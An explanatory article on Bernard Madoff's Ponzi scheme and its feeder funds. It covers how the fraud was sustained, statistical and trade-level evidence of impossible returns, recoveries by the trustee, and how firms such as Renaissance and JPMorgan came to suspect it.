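# Madoff's feeder funds and the investors who did not ask

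## What were the Madoff feeder funds?

The Madoff feeder funds were investment funds that collected money from clients around the world and passed it, for a fee, to Bernard Madoff, a New York broker. A feeder fund is any fund that gives its clients' money to another manager instead of investing it itself, a common and lawful arrangement. But Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money while reporting profits that do not exist. By the time it collapsed in December 2008, some of the feeders had been sending him money for almost two decades. The feeders' managers were mostly professionals, and clients paid them partly to check on whoever ended up with the money.

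### A real business and a false one

Madoff founded his firm in 1960, and part of it was a real business that grew into one of the largest market makers in the United States. A market maker is a dealer who is ready to buy or sell a share at any time and earns the small gap between the buying and selling prices. By 1992 the firm was trading about $740 million of shares a day, equal to 9% of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange, and Madoff had served as chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. In its last years the firm was called Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC, or BLMIS.

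The advisory business, which managed other people's money, sat on a separate floor. According to the *Complaint* (2008) filed on 11 December by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Madoff kept the firm's financial statements "under lock and key" and was cryptic with employees about the advisory side. He told clients that he followed a strategy called split-strike conversion, which involved owning shares in large US companies, buying put options to protect against falls, and selling call options, which capped gains. Clients' statements showed steady returns of around 10% a year, but the trades listed on them never took place. When he pleaded guilty, Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s. David Sheehan, the chief lawyer for the court-appointed trustee who is recovering customers' money, believes the advisory business was fraudulent from the start.

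### How the scheme paid its way, and how it failed

A Ponzi scheme can last because its operator needs cash for the reported profits only when customers withdraw them. Each year, the cash in hand changes by deposits minus withdrawals, while the total on customers' statements changes by the same amount plus the reported profit. The gap between what customers think they own and what exists therefore widens each year by exactly the profit reported.

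Suppose clients put $100 million into the scheme, which reports gains of 10% a year, and they withdraw that $10 million each year. Without new money, the scheme lasts ten years, and its statements show $100 million throughout. After five years only $50 million is left, so a request for $60 million would end the scheme. But every withdrawal has arrived on time, so the payments alone give clients no reason to worry. New deposits delay the collapse but increase what the scheme owes. Clients who leave their gains in the scheme help it most, since their balances compound on paper and they withdraw nothing. The scheme is insolvent from the first false profit, but it can pay every request as long as deposits keep pace with withdrawals.

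In the autumn of 2008 investors who had lost money elsewhere wanted cash, and Madoff's clients asked for theirs. In the first week of December he told a senior employee that clients had requested about $7 billion. The employee had believed the whole advisory business was worth between $8 billion and $15 billion. On 10 December Madoff's sons Mark and Andrew, both senior employees, challenged his plan to pay staff bonuses two months early. He took them to his apartment and told them the business was "basically, a giant Ponzi scheme", with losses he estimated at about $50 billion. He said he had $200 million to $300 million left and planned to give it to selected employees, family and friends. The sons alerted the authorities, and federal agents arrested Madoff the next day. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, was sentenced to 150 years and died in prison in 2021.

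### One client's money

Suppose a client in Geneva puts $1 million into a feeder fund. The fund's administrator, an outside company that keeps its books, checks the client's identity, enters the client in the register of shareholders and issues shares at the fund's current value. The fund's documents also name a custodian, the institution that holds a fund's securities. A custodian is normally separate from the manager who trades the securities, so that someone other than the manager can confirm they exist.

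The fund sends the $1 million to Madoff, and it goes into a BLMIS account at JPMorgan Chase. He buys nothing with it and keeps it there until he needs it to pay another customer.

In return, Madoff's office sends the fund trade confirmations and a monthly statement listing shares, options and Treasury bills. The administrator uses these to value the fund, subtracts the feeder's fees, divides by the number of fund shares and reports the result to the client in Geneva. An administrator would normally check the manager's list of holdings against an independent record from the custodian or the broker. Once a year an auditor examines the fund's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. For a large portfolio of securities, the auditor also needs outside evidence, usually a confirmation from whoever holds them. After seven years at 10% a year, the client's $1 million is reported as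 about $1.95 million before fees. If the client sells, the request goes up the same chain, and Madoff pays with other people's deposits.

With Madoff, every one of these checks depended on his own firm, BLMIS. It was responsible for choosing the trades, executing them as broker and holding the securities, because the custodians named in the feeders' documents had delegated custody to it. The same staff produced the trade confirmations and the account statements, so an administrator who compared them would find that they agreed. Fairfield Sentry, the largest feeder, had well-known firms in all three roles, with companies in the Citco group as administrator and custodian and PricewaterhouseCoopers as auditor. Another feeder, Herald, withdrew money from Madoff through a custodian in Luxembourg, HSBC Securities Services, according to Cayman Compass' *Madoff trustee settles with Cayman feeder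 funds*. Only cash could pass through that custodian, because the securities did not exist.

The SEC (2009) alleged that two programmers at BLMIS, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote and maintained the software that produced the false account statements and trade confirmations, as well as programs for reports that would mislead investors' representatives and regulators. A jury convicted both men in 2014. Their superior, Frank DiPascali, pleaded guilty in 2009. According to the SEC, he came to oversee the daily running of most of the scheme at Madoff's direction.

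### The main feeders

Fairfield Greenwich Group, a New York firm, had the most money with Madoff. Its main fund, Fairfield Sentry, opened its account with him in 1990. Sentry was a British Virgin Islands company that sold shares mainly to investors outside the United States. A news report from the week of Madoff's arrest, which the law firm Ajamie LLP reproduced, put the fund's size at $7.3 billion.

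Press reports from the same weeks gave about $3.3 billion for Tremont, a New York State hedge-fund firm owned by the insurer MassMutual, and about $2.8 billion for Kingate Global, a fund managed from London. J. Ezra Merkin's Ascot Partners had about $1.8 billion. Merkin, a New York hedge-fund manager and philanthropist, had met Madoff in the 1980s and socialized with him. He reached many of his investors through charitable and university boards. Nearly ten years after the collapse, his funds agreed to a $280 million settlement with the trustee, which spared him a trial, according to HedgeNordic's *Madoff trustee reaches $280 million accord with Merkin funds*.

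All these figures come from the balances on Madoff's statements, so they mix clients' real deposits with invented gains. They total roughly $15 billion. In January 2008, BLMIS told the SEC that its entire advisory business managed $17 billion for 23 clients, which would have left only about $2 billion for the thousands of other accounts it actually had.

Besides the four, many smaller feeders and several large banks channeled money to Madoff. Luxembourg Investment Fund, for example, invested only with BLMIS from September 2005, under the name of the bank UBS (Luxembourg). The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC, 2025), a nonprofit that protects the customers of failed brokerages, reported this when it announced a settlement. Other banks bought into the feeders for their own clients, some of which were funds with clients of their own, so a saver might be three or four steps removed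 from Madoff.

The people along these chains ranged from savers who had never heard of Madoff to employees who fabricated his records. Courts have argued ever since over where the feeder funds' managers fall in that range.

### Why Madoff worked through intermediaries

The feeder funds had salespeople and bank contacts in places like Geneva, Vienna and Seoul, where a Manhattan broker could not easily have raised billions himself. Madoff let them keep the management and performance fees that a hedge-fund manager normally charges and took only trading commissions, which made his account attractive to sell. Clients also tended to rely on the feeder's checks instead of doing their own, and they took their questions to the feeder.

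The feeder funds also kept Madoff's own list of clients shorter. He did not register as an investment adviser until 2006. Before then, US law exempted advisers with fewer than 15 clients from registering, and a fund could count as one client however many people had invested in it. Madoff had thousands of accounts and never qualified for the exemption, but a business that seemed to consist of a few large funds looked much smaller and more ordinary than the one he ran.

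An earlier case shows how fully an intermediary could occupy a regulator's attention. Frank Avellino and Michael Bienes were accountants whose practice had grown out of the firm of Madoff's father-in-law. They collected some $440 million from about 3,200 people, promising fixed returns, and placed the money with Madoff. In 1992 the SEC sued them for selling unregistered securities, and a court order of 17 November put a New York lawyer, Lee Richards, in charge of unwinding the business. Richards engaged Price Waterhouse to audit the partnership's own financial statements from 1984 to 1992, an assignment that did not include Madoff's books (Price Waterhouse, 1993).

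In interview notes that the SEC later released, an official recalled that Richards had found more than enough money to cover investors' claims, and that the investigators "were satisfied" it was not a Ponzi scheme. The official only vaguely remembered that the money had gone through Madoff, because the staff had focused on the missing registration. But the surplus at Avellino and Bienes showed only that Madoff could return their clients' money. A Ponzi scheme can do that for one group of investors if it has enough others. The staff would have had to examine Madoff's own accounts and trades to learn whether he had earned the money or taken it from someone else.

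Avellino and Bienes's investors got their money back, and many of them opened accounts directly with Madoff. Most of his later money came through private funds for wealthy Americans and offshore funds for foreigners. These funds could sell their shares without registering them, so they avoided the problem that had drawn the SEC's attention to Avellino and Bienes.

### What customers lost and what they have got back

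Prosecutors added up the balances on about 4,800 client accounts as of 30 November 2008 and got $64.8 billion, which newspapers still round to $65 billion. Most of that money had never existed. The real loss is the principal, the money customers had put in and not taken out. An older estimate of that loss, repeated by HedgeNordic, was $17.5 billion. The trustee now estimates it at about $20 billion.

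That trustee is Irving Picard, whom a federal court appointed on 15 December 2008 to recover money for Madoff's customers. As Picard (2026) explains in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, he measures each claim as deposits minus withdrawals because the balances were fabricated. A customer who put in $1 million, took out $400,000 and had a statement showing $2.5 million has a claim for $600,000. A customer who put in $1 million and took out $1.3 million has no claim, and Picard may sue to recover the extra $300,000, which is known as a clawback. Customers who wanted to claim the balance on their last statement challenged this method, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2011 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. The method also accounts for much of the missing principal, which had gone to other customers, most of whom did not know they were spending it.

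*Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026) lists $20.315 billion in allowed claims and $15.378 billion in recoveries as of 31 March 2026. Customers had received $15.377 billion, including about $851 million in advances from SIPC. Allowed claims can still grow, because a fund that settles and returns its withdrawals can then claim the amount it returned. Picard allowed another $759 million of claims in the six months to March. The liquidation has cost $2.8 billion, which SIPC pays from a levy on the securities industry and not from the recoveries. *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work*, a page by Picard's law firm, BakerHostetler, gives a later recovery figure of more than $15.485 billion in a chart dated 21 August 2026.

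Customers with smaller claims have recovered a larger share of what they were owed. The Madoff Trustee's *Statements & Press Releases* (2026) report that 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts with allowed claims had been repaid in full by February, including every account with a claim of up to $1.824 million. Larger claimants had received about 73% of what they were owed, plus the SIPC advance.

Most people who invested through a feeder fund cannot claim from Picard, the trustee, because Madoff's customer was the fund. Of the 16,521 claims the trustee received, he denied 10,734 because the claimant had no account with BLMIS, according to figures that the Madoff Trustee (2026) published in July. These investors depend on what their fund recovers and passes on. Many also received money from the Madoff Victim Fund, a separate pool of assets seized by the US Department of Justice, which accepted claims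 from indirect investors. It made its tenth and last payment on 30 December 2024 (Westfair Online, 2024). The Yeshiva World's *Madoff Victim Fund Completes Final Payout, Recoups $4.3 Billion for Swindled Investors* reports that it paid 40,930 victims, who recovered an average of 93.71% of their verified losses, including recoveries from other sources.

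## What could be seen in the returns and the paperwork?

Madoff's strategy was simple enough to check with arithmetic against Fairfield Sentry's reported monthly returns. Anyone with the account statements and trade confirmations could also compare the reported trades with public prices and trading volumes.

### One month of split-strike conversion

According to Fairfield Sentry's own description, Madoff bought a group of 40 to 50 stocks that would move closely with the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. He also bought put options and sold call options on the index, each set covering roughly the full value of the stocks. A put pays its owner when the index falls below an agreed level, called the strike, and a call pays when the index rises above its strike. The money from selling the calls paid for most of the puts.

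Suppose a basket of shares costs $100 and moves exactly with the index. The investor buys a one-month put with a strike 2% below today's level and sells a one-month call with a strike 2% above it. If traders expect share prices to swing by about 20% a year, each option is worth a little under $1.50, so the two premiums roughly cancel.

| Index over the month | Shares | Put (strike 98) | Call (strike 102) | Total |
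|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | $95 | pays $3 | nothing | $98 |
| Stays flat | $100 | nothing | nothing | $100 |
| Rises 5% | $105 | nothing | costs $3 | $102 |

The investor earns the index's return for the month, which the two strikes limit to between −2% and +2%, plus dividends and any difference between the two premiums. The put limits a loss but cannot turn it into a gain.

The investor can move the strikes to earn something in a flat month. Selling a call at 101 and buying a cheaper put at 96 brings in about $1, but the investor then loses 3% instead of 2% if the shares fall 5%. If both strikes are at 100, the options cancel every movement in the shares, and the position earns only the Treasury bill rate, as Bernard and Boyle (2009) prove in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*. So using options to make returns steadier also lowers the average return.

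A client asked Edward Thorp, a mathematician and hedge-fund manager, to review its investments, which included an account with Madoff. In his own write-up, which the website Trend Following has reposted, Thorp explained that a long series of fairly priced options with no net cost should add nothing to a portfolio's return.

### Fairfield Sentry's record

Bernard and Boyle analyzed Sentry's 215 monthly returns from December 1990 to October 2008. The returns averaged 0.84% a month, or 10.59% a year, with a volatility (annualized standard deviation) of 2.45%. Over the same period, the S&P 500 returned 9.64% a year including dividends, and its volatility was 14.28%, about six times Sentry's. Sentry's Sharpe ratio, the return above the Treasury-bill rate divided by volatility, was 2.47, compared with about 0.35 for the index.

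Losses were rare and small. Sherwood News counted 198 months of gains out of 215 and a worst month of −0.64%. In *Initial Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* (2026), Hirsch, a due diligence consultant, counted gains in 208 of 216 months in Fairfield's accounts at BLMIS. The difference probably comes from Fairfield's fees, which would have turned some small gains into small losses. The trustee's lawyers hired Hirsch, at $535 an hour, as an expert witness in their suit against Fairfield's companies and partners, and the defendants' expert disputes what her report implies about them.

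Bernard and Boyle estimated what the strategy could have earned by simulating an investor who held the S&P 500 throughout. Each month this investor bought a put 5% below the index and sold a call 5% above it, settled both at the month's end and reinvested everything. They priced the options with the standard Black-Scholes formula, using the VIX, a measure of the volatility that option prices imply, and ignored trading costs. The simulated investor earned 11.68% a year, slightly more than Sentry, but with a volatility of 10.72% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.66. Sentry's average return was therefore plausible, but not with such steady results.

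Even that simulation overstated the strategy's return, because it priced both options at the same volatility. In practice, investors pay extra for protection against a fall, so puts below the index cost more, relative to the formula, than calls above it. Bernard and Boyle's market data implied a volatility of 20.34% for the puts and 14.92% for the calls. When they priced the options at these volatilities, the strategy's return fell by about five percentage points a year.

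Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from Madoff Fraud*, tried to match Madoff's low volatility. According to Bernard and Boyle's summary, they could do this by buying puts with strikes almost at the current index level, but the return also became very low. To reproduce Madoff's results they had to add 8.5% a year, as if he were an outstanding stock picker, and they had not allowed for the extra cost of the puts. Bernard and Boyle note that a manager with that much skill would not have needed to buy so much protection.

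Bernard and Boyle also calculated the highest Sharpe ratio that options could theoretically achieve. In the Black-Scholes model it is √(e^(((μ − r)/σ)²T) − 1), where μ is the expected return on the index, r the interest rate, σ the volatility and T the period in years. With a 10% expected return, 4% interest and 20% volatility, the limit over one year is 0.31, compared with 0.29 for holding the index. Under the same assumptions, the strategy's correlation with the index stays above 0.73, where 1 means two returns move in step and 0 means they are unrelated. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist who repeatedly warned the SEC, had reported a correlation of 0.3 for Sentry in 2005.

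However, these limits may not apply to a manager who moves in and out of the market, because the calculations assume the investor is always in it. Madoff said he held the basket for short periods and kept the money in Treasury bills the rest of the time. If he had bought only before the market rose, he could have earned steady gains with a low correlation.

Hirsch tested Madoff's market timing by listing the 84 times between December 1991 and September 2008 when Madoff reported entering the market. The S&P 100 rose during 46 of those periods, or 55%, no better than its usual record of rising in 60% of months. Yet Fairfield's accounts gained in all 46, and also in 36 of the 38 periods when the index fell. Dividends and option premiums could cover a small fall, so the count alone does not prove fraud. In Hirsch's breakdown of the returns above the Treasury-bill rate from 2000 to 2008, market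 timing accounted for only 4.4%. The largest part, 57.9%, came from buying and selling shares at better prices than the day's average.

Investors could also compare Madoff's returns with those of Gateway, a US mutual fund that had followed a similar strategy with S&P 500 shares since 1988. From January 1991 to November 2008, Gateway had 56 losing months and a largest fall from a peak of 18.5%, compared with eight losing months and 0.5% for the Fairfield accounts. While share prices slumped between 2000 and 2002, Gateway lost about 2% in total and the Fairfield accounts gained 46%. The two funds did not trade identically, but their stated protection against losses should have produced broadly similar results in a long decline.

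### Were there enough options?

The strategy needed enough options to cover all the shares. One S&P 100 contract covers $100 for each point of the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 550. Protecting $7 billion of shares therefore takes about 127,000 puts, and the strategy also requires selling about as many calls.

In April 2004, BLMIS's statements for the Fairfield accounts reported buying back 80,839 calls with a strike of 560, which covered about $4.5 billion. The total for all Madoff's clients was larger. In an email to the regulator that the SEC later released, an informant estimated that Madoff managed $8 billion to $10 billion under the strategy. At the same index level, that would have required 145,000 to 182,000 calls and as many puts. The $17 billion that BLMIS itself reported in January 2008 would have required about 309,000 of each.

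Open interest, the number of contracts outstanding at the end of a day, sets one limit on such positions. Trading volume sets another, because anyone who opens a position on an exchange has to trade the contracts. Hirsch compared the Fairfield accounts with the daily volume on the Chicago Board Options Exchange. Of 912 separate call trades, 526 were larger than the whole market's volume in that option that day, and the problem began as early as 1997. In 2008 the oversized call trades came to almost 200,000 contracts, while the exchange's total volume in the same options on the same days was 3,963. On 18 October 2001 the statements showed 19,186 calls bought in a series that did not trade at all. Hirsch found 20 cases like that.

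She totaled the value of the shares covered by open S&P 100 calls that fitted the strategy, with strikes 1% to 3% above the index and less than three months to run. She concluded that even on the highest day in each month, there were too few of these calls for the hedging that Madoff's reported assets required. These comparisons favored Madoff, because the volume figures covered only Fairfield's accounts and not the other feeders'.

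Fairfield's answer, which it was already giving investors in 2003, was that Madoff no longer used the exchange and instead traded over the counter, through private contracts with banks and dealers. Such trades do not appear in exchange volume, so the comparison would prove nothing if Fairfield's account were true.

Hirsch gives several reasons to doubt that the options were private contracts. The trade confirmations carried identification codes for the exchange's own S&P 100 options. A private contract needs a signed agreement covering collateral and default, but she found none for these trades in the files, and nobody named a counterparty. She also argues that dealers who took the other side would have hedged on the exchange and left a visible trace. That argument is weaker, since a dealer could have hedged some of the risk in the larger market for S&P 500 contracts. Her point about the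 size of the risk to a counterparty is also weaker. One of her examples is a trade worth about $2.8 million, a modest exposure for a large bank, though the total across all accounts would have been much bigger.

A fund manager could not rule out private trading on the volume figures alone. But the manager could easily check that explanation by asking for the name of one counterparty and calling it.

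### Odd, but an honest firm might do it

Madoff's returns were suspicious mainly because of the strategy that was supposed to have earned them, since steady returns alone were not proof of anything. In May 2001 the journalist Michael Ocrant reported in *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, now online at Institutional Investor, that traders, consultants and fund managers were questioning how consistent the returns were. According to a copy of the article that the SEC released, Sentry had the best risk-adjusted record of the 41 comparable funds in a database, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.4, but ranked third on volatility alone. Hirsch compared the accounts with funds run by famous managers. Israel Englander's Millennium made money in 88% of months, against 96% for Fairfield's accounts over the same period. For Jim Simons, she used a newer fund open to outside investors instead of Medallion, his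 best-known one, so her comparison probably makes Madoff look more exceptional than he would against the very best.

Madoff clearly chose to hold only Treasury bills at the end of each quarter. BLMIS reported being out of the market at 13 year-ends in a row, from 1995 to 2007, and at 25 quarter-ends in a row from September 2002. Even if the accounts had been in cash three-quarters of the time, 25 in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 tries. Hirsch sees no rational explanation, but Fairfield's staff had heard that Madoff preferred not to report his positions publicly, which a manager holding shares on 31 December had to do. A manager with a valuable strategy might well want to hide it. However, BLMIS earned only commissions on trades, which was itself strange, and a firm paid that way loses income when it sits in cash.

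Self-custody also had an ordinary explanation, since many brokers hold their customers' securities. It mattered more here because BLMIS also chose the investments. Madoff said he needed clients' cash on hand to act quickly, but according to Hirsch, he reported entering the market fewer than ten times a year and took days to do it.

*Why does Madoff matter?*, an article in Risk.net, described BLMIS's auditor as a three-person accountancy firm and included this among the things that proper due diligence could have revealed. Three people, however honest, could hardly have done a reliable audit of a business with billions in securities.

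BLMIS also sent its trade confirmations on paper, and they arrived around the settlement date, which for shares was then three business days after the trade. By then BLMIS knew how prices had moved and could have picked the best trades and backdated them, though the delay alone does not show that it did. Gil Berman, the consultant who reviewed the trades for Fairfield, testified that he raised the possibility of backdating in 2008.

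### At odds with the strategy

The prices BLMIS reported for its share trades were too good for the method Madoff described. He said he divided large orders into small pieces throughout the day, which should produce something close to the day's average price. Hirsch compared his reported prices with the day's average, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. From 1996 to 2008, 84.9% of the shares he reported buying cost less than the average, and 77.6% of those he reported selling sold for more. She calls this "statistically impossible", which it would be for a trader without special information. But a broker who could see customers' orders in advance might get such prices by front-running, which means trading ahead of those orders to profit from the price moves they will cause. Front-running is illegal but involves real trades, so the good prices contradicted Madoff's stated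 strategy but did not show that he had bought no shares.

Some of the option trades were bets unrelated to protecting shares. The statements showed a purchase of 28,931 puts on 29 August 2001, which BLMIS reported selling two days later for a gain of more than $15 million. In April 2004 it reported buying back all the calls it had sold and selling them again the next day, while keeping the shares and puts. The reported profit was over $19 million, about 80% of the month's gain. Without the calls, the accounts had no limit on their gains that night, although the strategy was meant to have one.

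The purchase in April 2004 also left Sentry's accounts more than $12 million overdrawn. In March 2005 BLMIS reported a similar trade that cost over $13 million, although the accounts that supposedly paid for it had received less than $600,000 in dividends and held almost no other cash. A broker can lend a client money overnight, but Fairfield told investors that the strategy involved no borrowing.

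### Impossible if the trades were real

A share cannot trade on an exchange above the day's high or below the day's low, because any such trade would set a new high or low. On 22 December 2006, BLMIS reported selling 136,118 shares of the drug company Merck at $44.61, but the day's high was $43.42. Hirsch found at least 922 share trades outside the day's range between 1990 and 2008, covering 123.6 million shares, and 391 option trades outside the range.

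Mistakes by clerks or faulty price records could explain a few of these. Honest firms correct mistakes, though, and Hirsch found only one occasion when BLMIS did. In December 2003 the statements showed purchases of 22 stocks at impossible prices, then sales at the same prices and new purchases within the range. The gains from all the out-of-range share trades came to only $13.5 million over 18 years, too little to explain Sentry's returns. The trades look more like carelessness by people making up a record than an attempt to inflate it.

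A trade reported at a price within the day's range could also be impossible. On 12 August 2003 BLMIS reported selling 883,356 shares of the insurer AIG at the day's highest price. AIG reached that price only in the last few minutes of trading, when 102,300 shares changed hands in the whole market.

The Treasury bill trades are weaker evidence. By Hirsch's count, 43% of the 5,748 trades after December 1999 fell outside the day's range. But dealers trade Treasury bills with each other, not on a single exchange, and small differences in rounding can push a price outside the range. When she widened the range by up to a tenth of a percentage point of yield, a substantial share of the trades still fell outside it.

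BLMIS reported trading options on days when no trades in them took place on the exchange, and the codes on its confirmations identified them as exchange options. Anyone who explained the discrepancy by saying the options were traded privately therefore also had to explain why BLMIS used the wrong codes.

### Was this visible before December 2008?

After a fraud collapses, people notice every oddity that fits and forget that honest firms can share those oddities. Suppose one fund in 1,000 is a fraud. If half of all frauds use a tiny auditor, but so do 5% of honest funds, a fund with a tiny auditor has only about a 1% chance of being a fraud. If half of all frauds report trades that could not have happened, but only one honest fund in 10,000 does, a fund with such trades has about an 83% chance of being a fraud. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a single impossible trade can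 be stronger evidence than a long list of red flags.

The bias ratio, which Adil Abdulali of the investment firm Protégé Partners described in 2006, compares the number of returns just above zero with the number just below it. A manager who reports small losses as small gains will have a high ratio. After the collapse, the risk-analysis firm RiskData (2009) found Madoff's ratio abnormally high compared with other equity hedge funds. Investors with Sentry's published returns could have calculated it two years before the collapse. The result would have given them reason to look more closely, but it would not have shown whether the cause was fraud, generous valuation or an unusual strategy.

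Ocrant's 2001 article pointed out that Gateway, which used a similar strategy, was far more volatile and earned less. Since at least 1999 the professional body for investment analysts had told its members to disclose where they kept clients' assets. The exchange's option volumes were public, and investors were asking Fairfield about them by November 2003. Hirsch says she advised a client to leave a Tremont fund that year, partly because the market's volume was too small for the amount Madoff said he managed. Checking a trade against the share's high and low for the day took minutes. Berman did this for Fairfield, and in May 1996 he reported that BLMIS had sold Oracle shares for $45.875 when the day's high was $44.50.

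Hirsch's full analysis would have been much harder at the time. She and Kroll, a consulting firm, assembled 18 years of trades in a database that no feeder is known to have built. Madoff reported thousands of share trades in each of the larger accounts, and most were inside the range, so someone who checked only a small sample might have found nothing. The minute-by-minute AIG comparison required data that few fund managers would have consulted. An investor in Sentry could not have done the analysis or the comparison, since the trade records went to the fund. But most of the large option trades were impossible on the exchange, so someone who checked even a few would probably have found one.

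Cameron Funkhouser, the defendants' expert, argues that Fairfield's behavior was consistent with a good-faith belief that BLMIS was trading. He points out that regulators had examined the firm, that Fairfield's partners invested their own money and that Madoff paid withdrawals. Hirsch replies in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* (2026) that regulators' routine examinations never covered Madoff's advisory business, and that she relied only on material available before the collapse. Funkhouser's points help explain why people trusted Madoff, but the reported trades were still impossible.

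Impossible trades showed that the paperwork was false, but the money could still have been there, which makes it harder to say the answer was obvious. In an early submission that the SEC released, one of Markopolos's three scenarios was that the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy. A front-runner, for example, might invent the same paperwork to hide real profits. The statements could not settle the matter because BLMIS produced all of them. The Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of US shareholdings, could have settled it, as could any bank that had supposedly sold Madoff a put.

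## Which investors, banks and journalists suspected something, and what did they do?

Most of the professionals who turned Madoff down did so because he would not meet them or because they could not work out where his returns came from. They never called a bank that had supposedly sold him a put, though such a call could have exposed him.

### Investors who stayed away

Gregory Curtis, chairman of the Pittsburgh advisory firm Greycourt, heard Madoff's pitch in 1987 and was impressed, but nobody from Madoff's side followed up. In 2001 a client who had run into Madoff at a French hotel asked Greycourt to get in touch. Madoff would not meet the firm or take its call. Greycourt advised against him, Curtis told Institutional Investor, because it rejected any manager who refused a due diligence meeting.

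Richard Bookbinder ran a small fund of hedge funds, which spreads its clients' money over several managers, and rejected Madoff several times. Bookbinder did not understand the source of the returns, could not meet the manager and objected to the auditor. Harris Alternatives, a Chicago firm with $10 billion in such funds, also stayed out. Its founder, Roxanne Martino, said there were "a lot of signs" and people were not looking for them, but did not say which check decided the matter. Martino thought Madoff's reputation for turning investors away also discouraged questions.

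In Geneva, a partner at the fund of funds Peak Partners reached the right conclusion about Madoff from outside facts alone, without his help. Knab (2008), in *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)*, describes this as patiently assembling a mosaic, a slower method than Greycourt's single phone call.

Banks had reason to look closely at Madoff's funds because clients kept asking them to finance investments there. Banks that provide such financing often insist on a managed account, in which the manager trades but a separate custodian holds the securities. *Madoff fraud puts focus on fund due diligence*, an article in Risk.net, reports that Madoff refused such accounts even when this put investments of up to $1 billion at risk. A separate custodian would have noticed that no shares arrived. A London banker whose firm had stayed out raised the same objection in *Madoff fraud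 puts focus on due diligence*: "He was doing custody, trading and administration." Société Générale, a large French bank, found several red flags during routine due diligence at Madoff's New York office in 2003 and kept away.

Most of the people who say they suspected Madoff told their stories after the collapse, when having turned him down made them look good. A firm that had declined for another reason might later remember it as suspicion. Documents from the time are better evidence. Around 10 December 1998 a manager at a JPMorgan fund of funds described Madoff's returns as "possibly too good to be true" and saw "too many red flags" to continue the review. The comment appears in the US Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014), an agreement with a statement of facts that the bank accepted as true. The same unit dropped Madoff again in 2007, partly because he would not meet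 its staff.

These firms kept their reasons to themselves or shared them only with clients. But a hedge-fund manager who had examined two of the feeders complained to the SEC in May 2003, without result. Hedgeweek's *SEC did not properly investigate Madoff’s trading, says inspector general* reports that the manager had checked with some of the largest brokers and found no sign of the options Madoff said he traded.

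### Renaissance halves its stake

Renaissance Technologies, Jim Simons's hedge-fund firm, already had money with Madoff through another fund when its doubts began. An SEC (2003) exhibit reproduces internal emails from November 2003 without the names, and Newsday identified Renaissance as their source.

On 13 November Nat Simons, a portfolio manager and Jim's son, passed on a former Madoff trader's remark that Madoff "cherry-picks trades" for the hedge fund. A consultant had also predicted that Madoff would have a serious problem within a year. Simons could not see why Madoff let others make so much money, including about $100 million a year for Fairfield. A total loss would wipe out 80% of the year's profits, and the investment had returned an average of only 12.16% a year. Simons proposed withdrawing unless the firm could get comfortable with the "regulatory tail risk", a small chance of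 a very costly intervention by the authorities.

Eight days later the firm's risk manager estimated how many shares Madoff could protect with exchange-traded options. Even if half the day's trading was in the strike Madoff used, and all of those trades were his, he could cover only $750 million. Spreading the trades over three days raised the limit to $2.1 billion, while colleagues' estimates of the money Madoff managed started at $5 billion. Dealers in private options had not noticed much volume either. Any dealer on the other side would have lost money steadily, because Renaissance's account always gained. The risk manager asked who that dealer might be and concluded, "None of it seems to add up."

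In about a week, Renaissance put together much of the case that Hirsch later made for the trustee. Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* summarizes what the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, learned about the firm's response. Some staff wanted to sell the whole stake, while others were reassured that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation, and they agreed to sell half. Newsday reports that the firm later sold the rest.

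Halving the stake was a sensible way to limit a loss while colleagues disagreed about the odds, and it let them avoid deciding whether the trades were real. But they were wrong to take comfort from the SEC, because the agency never checked Madoff's trades with an independent party.

Renaissance did not report its analysis either. An SEC examiner found the emails in April 2004 during a routine inspection of the firm. Eschwie (2004) told SEC colleagues in *E-mails obtained during IA examination* that, according to the firm, the writers had heard unsubstantiated chatter at a conference and "just overreacted". The firm also told the examiner that it had cut the holding because of the rate of return and to make it a smaller part of the portfolio. This explanation was partly true, since Nat Simons had complained about the return, but it left out the options arithmetic. The SEC later examined Madoff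 and missed the fraud.

### JPMorgan withdraws its own money

Madoff ran the scheme through a bank account at JPMorgan Chase. From about 1986 to December 2008 the account received about $150 billion, almost all from his investors. The banker in charge of the relationship believed the account held tens of millions of dollars, mainly for rent and other routine expenses. By 2008 the balance had reached $5.6 billion.

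Another part of the bank was investing in Madoff. From 2006 a trading desk in London sold notes that paid the return on a feeder fund, and it bought shares in the feeders to cover what it would owe. In June 2007 senior bankers asked to raise the amount the bank could lose on Madoff to $1.14 billion, for an estimated $55 million to $70 million in revenue. The written analysis listed wholesale fraud as the largest risk but called it "extremely unlikely". On 15 June the investment bank's chief risk officer refused to approve any increase unless the bank could examine Madoff's firm directly, and wrote that "we don't do $1 bio [billion] trust me deals". On 27 June, after a phone call with Madoff, the officer dropped that condition and approved up to $250 million, knowing that Madoff would allow no further checks.

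After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, JPMorgan told its traders to reduce their hedge-fund holdings, and one of its London analysts began to look into the feeders. In a memo of 16 October, the analyst reported that neither the bank nor the feeders could confirm Madoff's trades or that the assets existed. The analyst also wrote that staff at one feeder seemed "almost scared of Madoff". On 29 October JPMorgan reported Madoff to the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency, writing that his performance appeared "too good to be true - meaning that it probably is".

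The bank filed no such report in the United States. The London officer who wrote the UK report phoned the head of the bank's anti-money-laundering program in New York, failed to reach him and did not try anyone else on that team. Nobody told the bankers who handled Madoff's account, which was emptying quickly.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Balance in Madoff's account |
|---|---|---|
| August | Balance peaks | $5.6 billion |
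| 16 October | Analyst's memo | $3.7 billion |
| 29 October | Report to UK authorities | about $3 billion |
| Five business days later | Customers have withdrawn another $2.45 billion | about $550 million |
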